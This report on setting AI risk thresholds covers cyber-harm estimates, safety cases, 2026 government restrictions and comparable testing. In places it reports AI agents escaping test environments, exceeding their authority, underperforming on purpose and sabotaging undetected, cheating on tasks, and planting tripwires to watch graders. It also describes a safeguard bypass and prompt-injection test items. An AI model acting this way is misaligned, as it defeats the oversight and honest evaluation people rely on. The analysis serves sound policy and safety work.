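### How far the answer moves

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

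| Change | Added harm with public access |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| The model completes the simulated attack in two of ten tries | $55.9 billion |
| The model never completes it | $49.9 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents half the added phishing and other common crime | $43.1 billion |
| AI also raises the success rate of existing attempts | About $164 billion |

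The last figure, $164 billion, does not appear in the paper. It comes from applying Anterola and colleagues' higher success rates to every attempt in the six kinds of attack where they assume that AI improves the odds. They count only the extra attempts, although their general formula would also count any improvement in existing ones. In the Heron case, counting only the 200 extra attempts would give $30 million of added harm instead of $80 million. Which version is right depends on whether established criminals would also use the model, and many probably would.

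The conclusion about public access holds under all these changes, but much weaker models would also have exceeded a $1 billion limit. Even a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion, about 50 times the reference figure. The calculation uses the same numbers for phishing and other common crime however well the model does in the test, and those crimes make up 73% of the total. A government therefore could not use the limit to decide which models needed the strictest safeguards.

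The verdict on vetted access could change more easily. If the multipliers were just over three times too low, the added harm would exceed $1 billion. With the multiplier of 0.1 from the Heron case, it would be $6.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support these multipliers. An audit could supply some, for example by checking how often a developer accepts customers with false identities, or how often users get around its monitoring. Those measurements would be more useful for deciding between vetted and public access than a better estimate of world cybercrime.

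### A threshold without the dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack, regardless of these dollar totals. No model had completed the attack before 2026. The test would use the same software for every model and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, since models do better when they can work for longer.

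The proposed rule is meant to guard against lucky results by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. With the statistical method specified, however, any success at all is enough. One success in ten tries gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which would trigger the rule. Bad luck can also hide a capability, since a model that succeeds once in 20 tries on average would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. A common standard would need more tries, and negotiators would have to decide openly whether one success is enough.

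GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had crossed this line by April 2026. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher levels for models that find and exploit real flaws by themselves, and for those that can break into well-defended targets from start to finish. They propose a test of a model's ability to find and exploit flaws, but do not specify what score should trigger safeguards.

### Why biology has no number yet

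A biological attack requires several steps, including planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and delivery. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the practical steps together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, so the whole attack succeeds once in 2,000. Perfect advice on planning would raise this only to one in 1,000, while a tenfold improvement in the practical steps would raise it to one in 200. AI help with the difficult practical steps therefore matters most, but current tests measure these steps least well.

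Anterola and colleagues could not fill in the rest of the formula either. Researchers can check a cyber estimate against breaches and insurance claims, but there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern history to check a biological estimate against. The number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate for the whole chain, and the number of deaths is hypothetical, so experts can only estimate each of these.

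Trials have produced mixed results. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without the AI models of the time. In Anthropic's later trials with experts, scores on laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set a factor of two in advance as its warning sign. It then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the differences could be due to chance. A model might also have given less help if it detected that it was being tested.

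Models do much better on written tests. The best scored about 52% on a set of difficult virology questions, against about 22% for human experts. But a high score does not show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work with a model's help. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, still has room for higher scores and has been checked by other groups. They describe a possible future threshold, such as a doubling of the chance of success with most of the help coming at the practical steps, but do not claim that anyone could apply it today.

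States can set a threshold without a reliable estimate of a malicious project's chance of success. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting the threshold where a model is substantially more useful for such a project than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. The paper accepts that a novice with such a model might still have almost no chance of success if the materials were out of reach, but it prefers a cautious threshold because no reliable estimate of that chance exists. This is reasonable for a harm that could kill thousands, although testers would still have to argue about what "substantially" means, much as they do with the companies' own wording.

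### Measuring the pace of AI research

Nobody can calculate expected harm for automated AI research, because it has no precedent and no single route to harm. It could speed up progress until defences against misuse fell behind and people no longer understood the newest models. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold based on the speed of progress, which a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

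Anterola and colleagues derived their common threshold from OpenAI's threshold of fivefold progress for several months and Anthropic's of a doubling over a year. Three months at five times the normal speed gives (5 − 1) × ¼, or one extra year of progress. A year at double speed gives the same total, (2 − 1) × 1. However, a company that kept up double speed for years would never reach the fivefold threshold. Anterola and colleagues allow this because they want a minimum that all the companies have already implicitly accepted.

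To measure speed, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number:

speed ratio = (points gained ÷ years taken) ÷ normal points per year

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 161 points on its own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had 145. That 16-point gain is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.66 times the normal rate of 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the threshold, which would have required a gain of about 30 points in those 134 days.

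This is the easiest of the proposed thresholds to calculate, but a company could lower its measured speed by delaying a release, so auditors would need to know when it finished training the model. The normal rate must also come from a fixed period. Otherwise, each year's acceleration would raise the normal rate used for the next.

The index does not show whether AI caused the acceleration or the company bought more chips. Anterola and colleagues think faster progress might warrant extra safeguards in either case. That makes sense for a common standard, because hospitals and software makers would have less time to prepare. But the measurement comes late, since a model that breaks the trend is already available to help build the next one.

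### Updating the estimate as evidence arrives

In their January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, which, unlike a single formula, shows officials how to revise an estimate after a new test. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked questions, with a probability for each possible answer. When evidence changes one answer, the probabilities of the linked answers change too.

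In a small invented network, the first question is whether Heron can write expert-level attack software. Experts put the chance at 50%. If it can, 4% of extortion attempts will succeed, compared with 2% if it can't. The average success rate is therefore 3%, the figure used in the Heron case.

Testers then give Heron a task that 90% of capable models and 30% of other models would pass. If Heron passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. The expected success rate becomes 3.5%, and the added harm rises from $80 million to $110 million. If Heron fails, the chance falls to 12.5% and the added harm to $35 million.

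A real network would include many more questions, such as who the attackers are, how good the defences are and who can use the model. It could then estimate the probability that the risk has reached an "intolerable" level. Researchers have used such networks for ship collisions and for chains of accidents in chemical plants, where data are also scarce. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the approach with AI-assisted phishing but do not propose a definitive threshold.

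The approach quickly becomes laborious. If an outcome depends on ten yes-or-no questions, the experts must supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations of answers, unless they simplify the network. They must also revise the diagram when attackers change their methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, adds that a standard network cannot directly represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

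That later paper compares the network with step-by-step calculations of particular attacks, similar to the approach Anterola and colleagues use. These calculations estimate the damage and show which step AI makes easier. The network is better for combining many kinds of evidence and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A regulator could use both by entering the network's success rate into the harm formula, as in the Heron example.

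### Do the numbers give false precision?

Much of the $67.9 billion figure comes from informed guesses, although it looks like a measurement. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that complicated models were worth building with such poor data, because extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The estimates also depend on one another. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, yet most calculations assume that such abilities are independent. To account for these connections among ten inputs, someone would have to estimate the connection within each of 45 pairs.

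Comparing the results with real events would normally settle such doubts, but the catastrophes in question have not happened. Anterola and colleagues, for example, multiplied the chances of the separate steps in a major network intrusion and estimated an 8.4% chance of completing it, compared with the test result of 60%. They left the sevenfold difference as an open question.

But a threshold in words contains the same guesses. A company that says Heron gives criminals no "significant" help has implicitly judged how many would use it and how much more often they would succeed. If the company wrote down 1,050 attempts and a regulator expected 1,200, both could see that they disagreed about the number of attempts. At a 3% success rate, the added harm would be $57.5 million on the company's estimate and $80 million on the regulator's. They could then look for evidence on the number of attempts,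 whereas a dispute over the word "significant" wouldn't show them what evidence they needed.

The reply is right that numbers make disagreements easier to find, but stating numbers does not make them accurate, and the reply leaves out how a developer could abuse a precise limit. Under a $1 billion limit and the central estimate for Mythos Preview, a developer would pass with $0.68 billion if it claimed a multiplier of 0.01 for its vetted service, but fail with $1.36 billion if it claimed 0.02. Until someone measures the multiplier, the developer could choose the guess that lets it release the model.

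The workshop paper suggests the more modest aim of using these calculations to rank safeguards. Calculations with different assumptions may give different damage totals but still show that vetting users prevents more damage than a safety filter does. Officials can act on that ranking without knowing whether the total is $14 billion or $136 billion. A common standard could therefore require developers to publish their inputs and the range of results, and use them to compare release conditions. The evidence is too weak for a treaty that forbids release at exactly $1 billion in damage.

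### What governments would have to choose

Even with perfect estimates, governments would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable. Three governments could accept every figure in the Heron case and still make different decisions about release. One that tolerates $50 million of added harm a year would allow only vetted users, one that tolerates $100 million would also allow a public service, and one that tolerates $200 million would allow open weights. Jackson and colleagues describe the choice of an intolerable level as a "societal, not statistical" problem.

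| What evidence can help to estimate | What governments must choose |
|---|---|
| Attempts, success rates and losses with and without AI | How much added harm to accept |
| Deaths, damage and disruption from each kind of attack | Which harms count, and how to weigh them against benefits |
| The range of plausible results | Whether the average or the upper end must stay below the limit |
| How often safeguards fail | Whether to count unreliable safeguards at all |
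| The chance of a rare disaster | Whether to set a separate limit for it |

Whether the limit applies to the average estimate or the upper end of the range could determine whether a model is released. If Heron's added harm were $80 million on average but plausibly anywhere from $20 million to $300 million, it would pass a $100 million limit on the average and fail one on the upper end. Raman and colleagues mention both options. When the range overlaps the limit, they would have testers collect a larger sample before concluding that the model is below it. A larger sample can narrow the range in a trial with human participants, but it would not improve a guess about how many criminals will use a model.

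They also recommend a margin of safety, so that a threshold triggers when the risk is "substantial", before it becomes severe. For open weights, which a developer cannot withdraw, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. For some thresholds they would ignore safeguards, since users can often get around them. In the cyber figures, ignoring safety filters would raise $39.3 billion back to $67.9 billion. The size of the margin is partly a technical question about how wrong the tests might be, and partly a choice about whether it is worse to trigger too early or too late.

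A limit on expected harm would also treat very different dangers as equal. A certain loss of $80 million and a one-in-1,000 chance of an $80 billion disaster have the same expected harm. In the calculation for Mythos Preview, attacks that compromise a whole country account for only about $2.4 million of the $67.9 billion total. If their true contribution were 100 times higher, the total would rise by less than 0.4%. States that mainly fear catastrophe should therefore set a separate limit on the probability of one.

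Raman and colleagues want governments to set these limits with advice from affected communities and others outside the industry, and want developers to show that their models stay within them. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. But in their examples of complete thresholds, Raman and colleagues leave the percentages as "x%" and "y%". Agreeing on these numbers would be the hardest part of a negotiation, because damage that a rich country could repair within a year might be a catastrophe for a poor one.

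A single dollar limit would hide this difference. Adjusting the limit to the size of each country's economy would partly account for it, but the same injury would then count for less in a poorer country. Limits on deaths and on lost essential services avoid that problem and are easier to defend to people in other countries, who would bear some of the risk without having chosen it.

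## What should happen when a model crosses a threshold?

A threshold is useful only if crossing it obliges someone to act. The response can range from more testing to a halt in training, so a common standard would have to specify which response each result requires. Companies and the US government tried several responses in 2026. Companies usually judged their own evidence, and when the government intervened, it gave few reasons.

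### From more tests to a halt in training

| Consequence | What it achieves | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More testing | Shows more of what the model can do | Results may still be unclear |
| Stronger security | Makes the weights harder to steal | Can take months without preparation |
| Vetted access | Limits dangerous functions to customers the developer has checked | Small hospitals and foreign researchers may not qualify |
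| Delayed release | Gives software makers time to repair flaws | Customers wait, and a rival may release first |
| Ban on open weights | Lets the developer keep monitoring and updating the model | Ends private and offline use |
| Ban on any release | Keeps all outsiders from using the model | The company alone benefits from it |
| Limits on internal use | Restricts staff to named purposes, such as finding faults | Slows the company's research |
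| Halt to training | Stops the model from gaining abilities | Also stops training meant to make it safer |

The order is approximate because the same measure can affect companies differently. For example, a ban on open weights could ruin a company whose business depends on publishing them but would cost nothing to one that never does.

The response also has to suit the danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model with very advanced hacking skills can cause harm either when an attacker uses it or when it takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Vetting customers helps only against attackers. If a model tends to break out of its test environment, the developer must restrict internal use or training, even if the model is never sold.

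Standards also need a rule for unclear test results. OpenAI took more than three weeks to determine whether Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, and meanwhile it delayed parts of the model's development and release. A common standard could require every developer to do the same, following the stricter rule until tests show that the milder one is enough.

### A sample rule for cyberattacks

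The table is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. The security levels are RAND's.

| What tests show | Minimum security | Outside users | The developer's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model adds little to what attackers can do with existing open models | SL2 | Any release, including open weights | Ordinary monitoring |
| It automates attacks on ordinary business networks | SL3 | Public service with filters; full cyber functions for vetted users; no open weights | Live monitoring of agents |
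| It breaks into well-defended systems without human help | SL4 | Vetted users; a public version only if a regulator accepts the developer's safety case | Use starts after the model passes a test of whether it respects limits |
| It does this and also often exceeds its authority in tests | SL4 | No release | Work on finding and correcting the fault; other training stops |

The security requirements may be the hardest to meet. If leading developers are at about SL3, a model could learn to break into well-defended systems before its developer could protect it from state hackers. The rule would then have to require the developer to stop work on the model or to upgrade its security by a deadline.

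Some models will not fit a single row. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access and assign each system to the strictest tier indicated by any of four measures: its abilities, its independence, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. A model that is mediocre at hacking but can rent its own servers and start other agents would therefore face strict rules. This is a cautious way to combine test results, although one badly designed measure could restrict a harmless model.

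### Why internal use needs its own rule

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's internal tests, so a ban on releasing the model would not have stopped them. Staff may also use a model with fewer safeguards than customers get, and give it access to the company's code and training systems. An agent with that access could weaken the company's monitoring or interfere with the next model.

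According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), staff could use Astra only after it passed an alignment evaluation. The company also isolated models like Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of them and monitored everything they did, including their written reasoning.

Monitoring has become harder, however. OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI says these results come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules than Sol overall. A rule that relies on monitoring should still require developers to measure how often a model can evade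 the monitors.

Without other measures, a ban on release could make internal use riskier. The company would keep using its most capable model for its own research, but outside researchers would lose the chance to find the model's faults.

### Why open weights need an earlier decision

Because nobody can recall published weights, any decision to forbid publication has to come first.

The tests before publication also have to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing costs. Other researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's customisation service, but in that case the developer could detect the attempt and cut off access. Testers of open weights should therefore remove the safeguards themselves and connect the model to good tools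 before they measure its abilities.

They would still have to guess how much better those tools will become. One precaution would be to host a model for a trial period, perhaps six months, before publishing its weights. Its developer could watch how people used it and cancel publication if a serious problem appeared. Even a long trial can miss a danger that depends on later tools.

Delaying the release of weights has drawbacks, because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, repeat experiments and audit it independently. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for less capable models and withhold them only near the frontier. That restriction should also have an exception when equally capable weights are already public, since withholding another set would protect few people.

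### Making the developer prove its case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must show the regulator how they control major hazards.

Applied to AI, this would require a developer to show that a model's risk was acceptable before taking the next step, instead of requiring a regulator to show that the model was too dangerous. Raman and colleagues recommend this "affirmative safety" approach to encourage compliance with risk thresholds.

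Suppose the developer of the imaginary model Heron wants to offer it to vetted security firms. Its safety case could make four claims:

- the vetting keeps out impostors;
- filters and monitoring stop a customer who misuses Heron;
- Heron does not attack systems outside its task;
- thieves cannot copy the weights.

An examiner would check the evidence for each claim and look for any single failure that would undermine several claims. For example, a criminal using an account stolen from an honest firm would get past the vetting and might look normal to the monitors.

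Astra's results show how much such a case depends on several safeguards working together. The model refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

The calculation shows why a safety case should include how quickly the company detects repeated attempts, as well as how often the model refuses. It is simplified, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

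Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review found that its safety case was done badly, partly because the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer would be tempted to assume the same about its model and would have a large financial interest in that conclusion, so examiners need the power to run their own tests and reject the case. Their tests could still miss abilities that a model hid.

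### How the restrictions of 2026 began and ended

| Decision | Who decided | Evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government barred foreign nationals; Anthropic disabled both models for everyone | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | After 18 days, with a new filter |
| 26 June: limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners | OpenAI, at the US government's request | No public evidence | The government cleared a broad launch, according to a report of 8 July |
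| After July's break-in: pause some frontier training | OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Smaller runs continued after two weeks; a large one restarted on 28 August |
| 3 September: release Astra with restricted cyber functions | OpenAI | Its own tests and expert assessments | OpenAI planned wider access for defenders |
| September: pause training and other work with tools on its most capable models | OpenAI | An agent got past a network filter | OpenAI said it would resume once confident in additional safeguards |
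| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests | OpenAI has since tested another version, GPT-6.2 Astra |

A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic the June directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, and the government described a possible bypass only orally. The method essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed the underlying report and concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

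That is the company's account of evidence against its own product, so it calls for some caution. But Anthropic made a strong general objection that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, hardly any frontier model could stay on the market, because every developer's safeguards have such bypasses. A common rule should be based on how much more harm a bypass lets attackers do than they already can with other models.

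Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and US government researchers tested it. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the relaxation of the controls. The restriction ended after this repair, but the public could not tell what success rate the government had required of the filter.

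OpenAI published more of its evidence on Astra. The model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some answers in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

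The public version of GPT-6 Astra could help with defensive work such as checking code but would not create attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Before release, OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding systems when their assigned task was very hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of simulated tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. This was encouraging evidence for release, but OpenAI designed the test, decided what result was good enough, and stood to profit from Astra.

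The September decisions show that such evidence may not last. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported problems with GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after its predecessor's release. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the new pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Each new version therefore needs its own tests, even if its predecessor behaved well.

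OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop valuable work for safety reasons. They do not show that a less cautious company would stop, or that OpenAI would have accepted a longer pause if a regulator had asked for one.

### What governments can block

The European Union has the clearest legal power to restrict a general-purpose model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it. Officials can first discuss the problem with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

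The Commission could therefore force a company to stop offering Heron in Europe, but it has much less control over a model that an American or Chinese company uses only internally.

The United States has a voluntary process under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires officials to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the NSA uses to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare.

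The order expressly creates no licence requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a developer could decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The test also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) presents the government test as a foundation for a mandatory system. That is plausible within the United States, but a classified American test would be a poor basis for a common threshold because other governments could not repeat it.

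The process became less voluntary in practice ten days after the government signed the order, when it used export controls against Anthropic. Because the directive relied on export controls, it singled out foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, instead of people likely to misuse the models. It would have excluded the British institute that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

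Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls these steps together a licensing system without rules from Congress. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the arrangement a preapproval regime. Both descriptions fit the June cases, but two cases do not show that the government will control every release.

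Officials reportedly completed the detailed framework in early August. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that they had not published it and that it was unclear whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, American developers could not freely submit their models to a joint international test.

### When rivals do not match the safeguards

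Some developers reserve the right to relax their own rules in response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

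This argument, like Google DeepMind's reasoning about releases, has some force when the danger comes from customers, but it does not work for accidents. If a Heron agent gets into a water utility's systems, it can do the same damage whether or not a rival has released a dangerous model. A rival's carelessness also doesn't make Heron's weights harder to steal.

A common standard could let a developer cite a rival's release when asking to relax customer restrictions, but not when asking to weaken isolation, internal monitoring or weight security. A regulator should check that the rival's model is as capable as the developer's own. Otherwise, one company's exaggerated advertising could give all the others an excuse to relax their customer restrictions.

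### Fixed bans or case-by-case decisions?

A fixed ban is predictable and gives officials less room to favour particular companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a secret process that gives one American political party early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other. Kristian Stout is concerned about innovation. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he worries that case-by-case reviews could favour established companies and give future administrations too much leverage.

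Secrecy can also turn a temporary restriction into a lasting one. Just Security pointed out that the 30-day period in the American order comes before release to trusted partners, not to the public. The government and a developer could keep a model within that small group indefinitely.

The main argument against fixed bans is that the same ability may be both dangerous and useful. Astra's ability to find unknown software flaws could help a criminal, but OpenAI has begun reporting the two flaws from its test so that the software's maintainers can fix them. The same biological knowledge could help a malicious group or a vaccine laboratory.

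Limiting access to vetted users preserves some of these benefits. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all now restrict their strongest cyber functions this way. But criminals also attack organisations that have not passed vetting. The American order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that may need these tools, and such organisations may have nobody to complete a complicated application.

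Safeguards on a public model also have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Before the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic's customers had already complained that its safeguards were too broad. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much useful work its customers lost, so a regulator can't yet compare that loss with the attacks prevented.

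Fixed bans are easiest to justify for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model above a danger threshold. A ban on running such a model's agents without isolation also makes sense, because an accident could harm people who never agreed to the risk. Decisions about hosted services can depend more on the case, since a developer can restrict a service and later restore it.

Case-by-case decisions still need rules. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping dangerous test details classified but publishing a general standard, so developers know whether officials will review their model. Anthropic, itself a developer, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by law. Such a law could let the government block a release for 30 days by emergency order, as long as it gave the developer written reasons and a quick appeal. To extend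 the order, the government would have to show its evidence to an independent examiner.

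## How could states check one another's tests and safeguards?

An examiner that satisfies its own government may not convince a rival government, which would want to know what a test result means and whether the developer really has the safeguards it claims. The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September don't help answer either question because they have no verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) pointed out.

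### Why one model gets several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse more of its earlier work.

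The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, but 62.7% on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also corrected a comparison that it and many others had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%. A negotiator comparing an American model with a Chinese one could easily make the same mistake.

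OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score tripled once the model could retain its reasoning and condense its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). A developer has a commercial reason to look for such settings when a high score impresses customers, but would have a reason not to look if a high score brought stricter rules.

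Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated on some tasks, and METR (2026) obtained three very different estimates depending on how it counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
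| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If an agreement required stronger safeguards above 40 hours, Sol's central estimate would fall below that threshold under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Both results are defensible. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding the cheat may take the same skill as breaking into a hospital's network.

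Models can also notice that they are being tested. During the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents reasoned about the evaluation, which the company calls "metagaming". Some planted hidden tripwires to observe what was grading them and told other agents what they learned, according to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*. A model that recognises a test could behave well only while examiners are watching, or do badly on purpose to stay below a threshold. When testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could already do so undetected. Examiners can look for such behaviour in a model's written reasoning, which METR could read for Sol before release, according to R&D World. A foreign institute that sees only the final answers would be much less likely to notice it.

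### What a shared protocol would have to fix

| Item | What testers should record or do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the weights | A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses |
| Tools | The harness, memory and internet access | Astra's score changed by 37 points |
| Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability | Attempts, computing budget and hours of expert work | A low score may only mean that nobody tried hard |
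| Safeguards | Results with filters on and with filters off | A thief can remove filters that would stop a customer |
| Scoring | What counts as success, with a rule for cheating | Sol's estimate varied more than twentyfold |
| Access to reasoning | Which reasoning examiners could read | It may show that the model recognised the test |
| Retesting | Which changes to the model or its tools require a new test | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in tests, though its predecessor had done well |

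The fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the weights file. Any change to the file produces a different code, and the code does not reveal the weights. Matching codes can show that a company is using the same model it submitted, if someone both sides trust watches the calculation each time.

Testers would need two harnesses for most purposes. A common harness lets them compare models from different countries, and Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for that comparison. To decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, they should use the figure from the best harness they can build, which for Astra is 99.9%, because an attacker would also use the best harness they could build.

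Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on internal proprietary tests, which outsiders cannot use to confirm a result. But if the test questions were public, developers could train their models on the answers. Each government could instead write its own questions, publish a fingerprint of the file before the test and reveal the questions afterwards. The rival could then confirm that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the scores. Once revealed, the questions would be useless for the next test, so both governments would have to keep writing new ones.

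### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, has the most experience with shared protocols. The signatories of the Paris Declaration recognised that the Network could help make methods and results more comparable, according to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a February 2025 exercise that examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. In July 2025 the Network published a third exercise, on agents.

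*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not from the United States or China. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 158 tasks in English that the participants translated into eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, a larger closed model and a smaller one with open weights.

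Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file that contained a malicious instruction. A third group were ordinary requests that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets when one contained a password. The tools only simulated their effects, so a mistake could not hurt anyone. Two other models judged each agent's actions, and people checked the judgements.

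The testers calculated two main figures:

pass rate = tasks that people marked as passed ÷ all tasks

discrepancy rate = tasks on which people and the judging model disagreed ÷ tasks that people could assess

Refusing counted as a pass on harmful tasks and a failure on harmless ones. An agent that refused everything would score 90% on a test where 90% of the tasks were harmful, and 10% on a test where 10% were. Two countries could use the same scoring rules and still get pass rates that can't be compared, unless they also agreed on the mix of harmful and harmless tasks.

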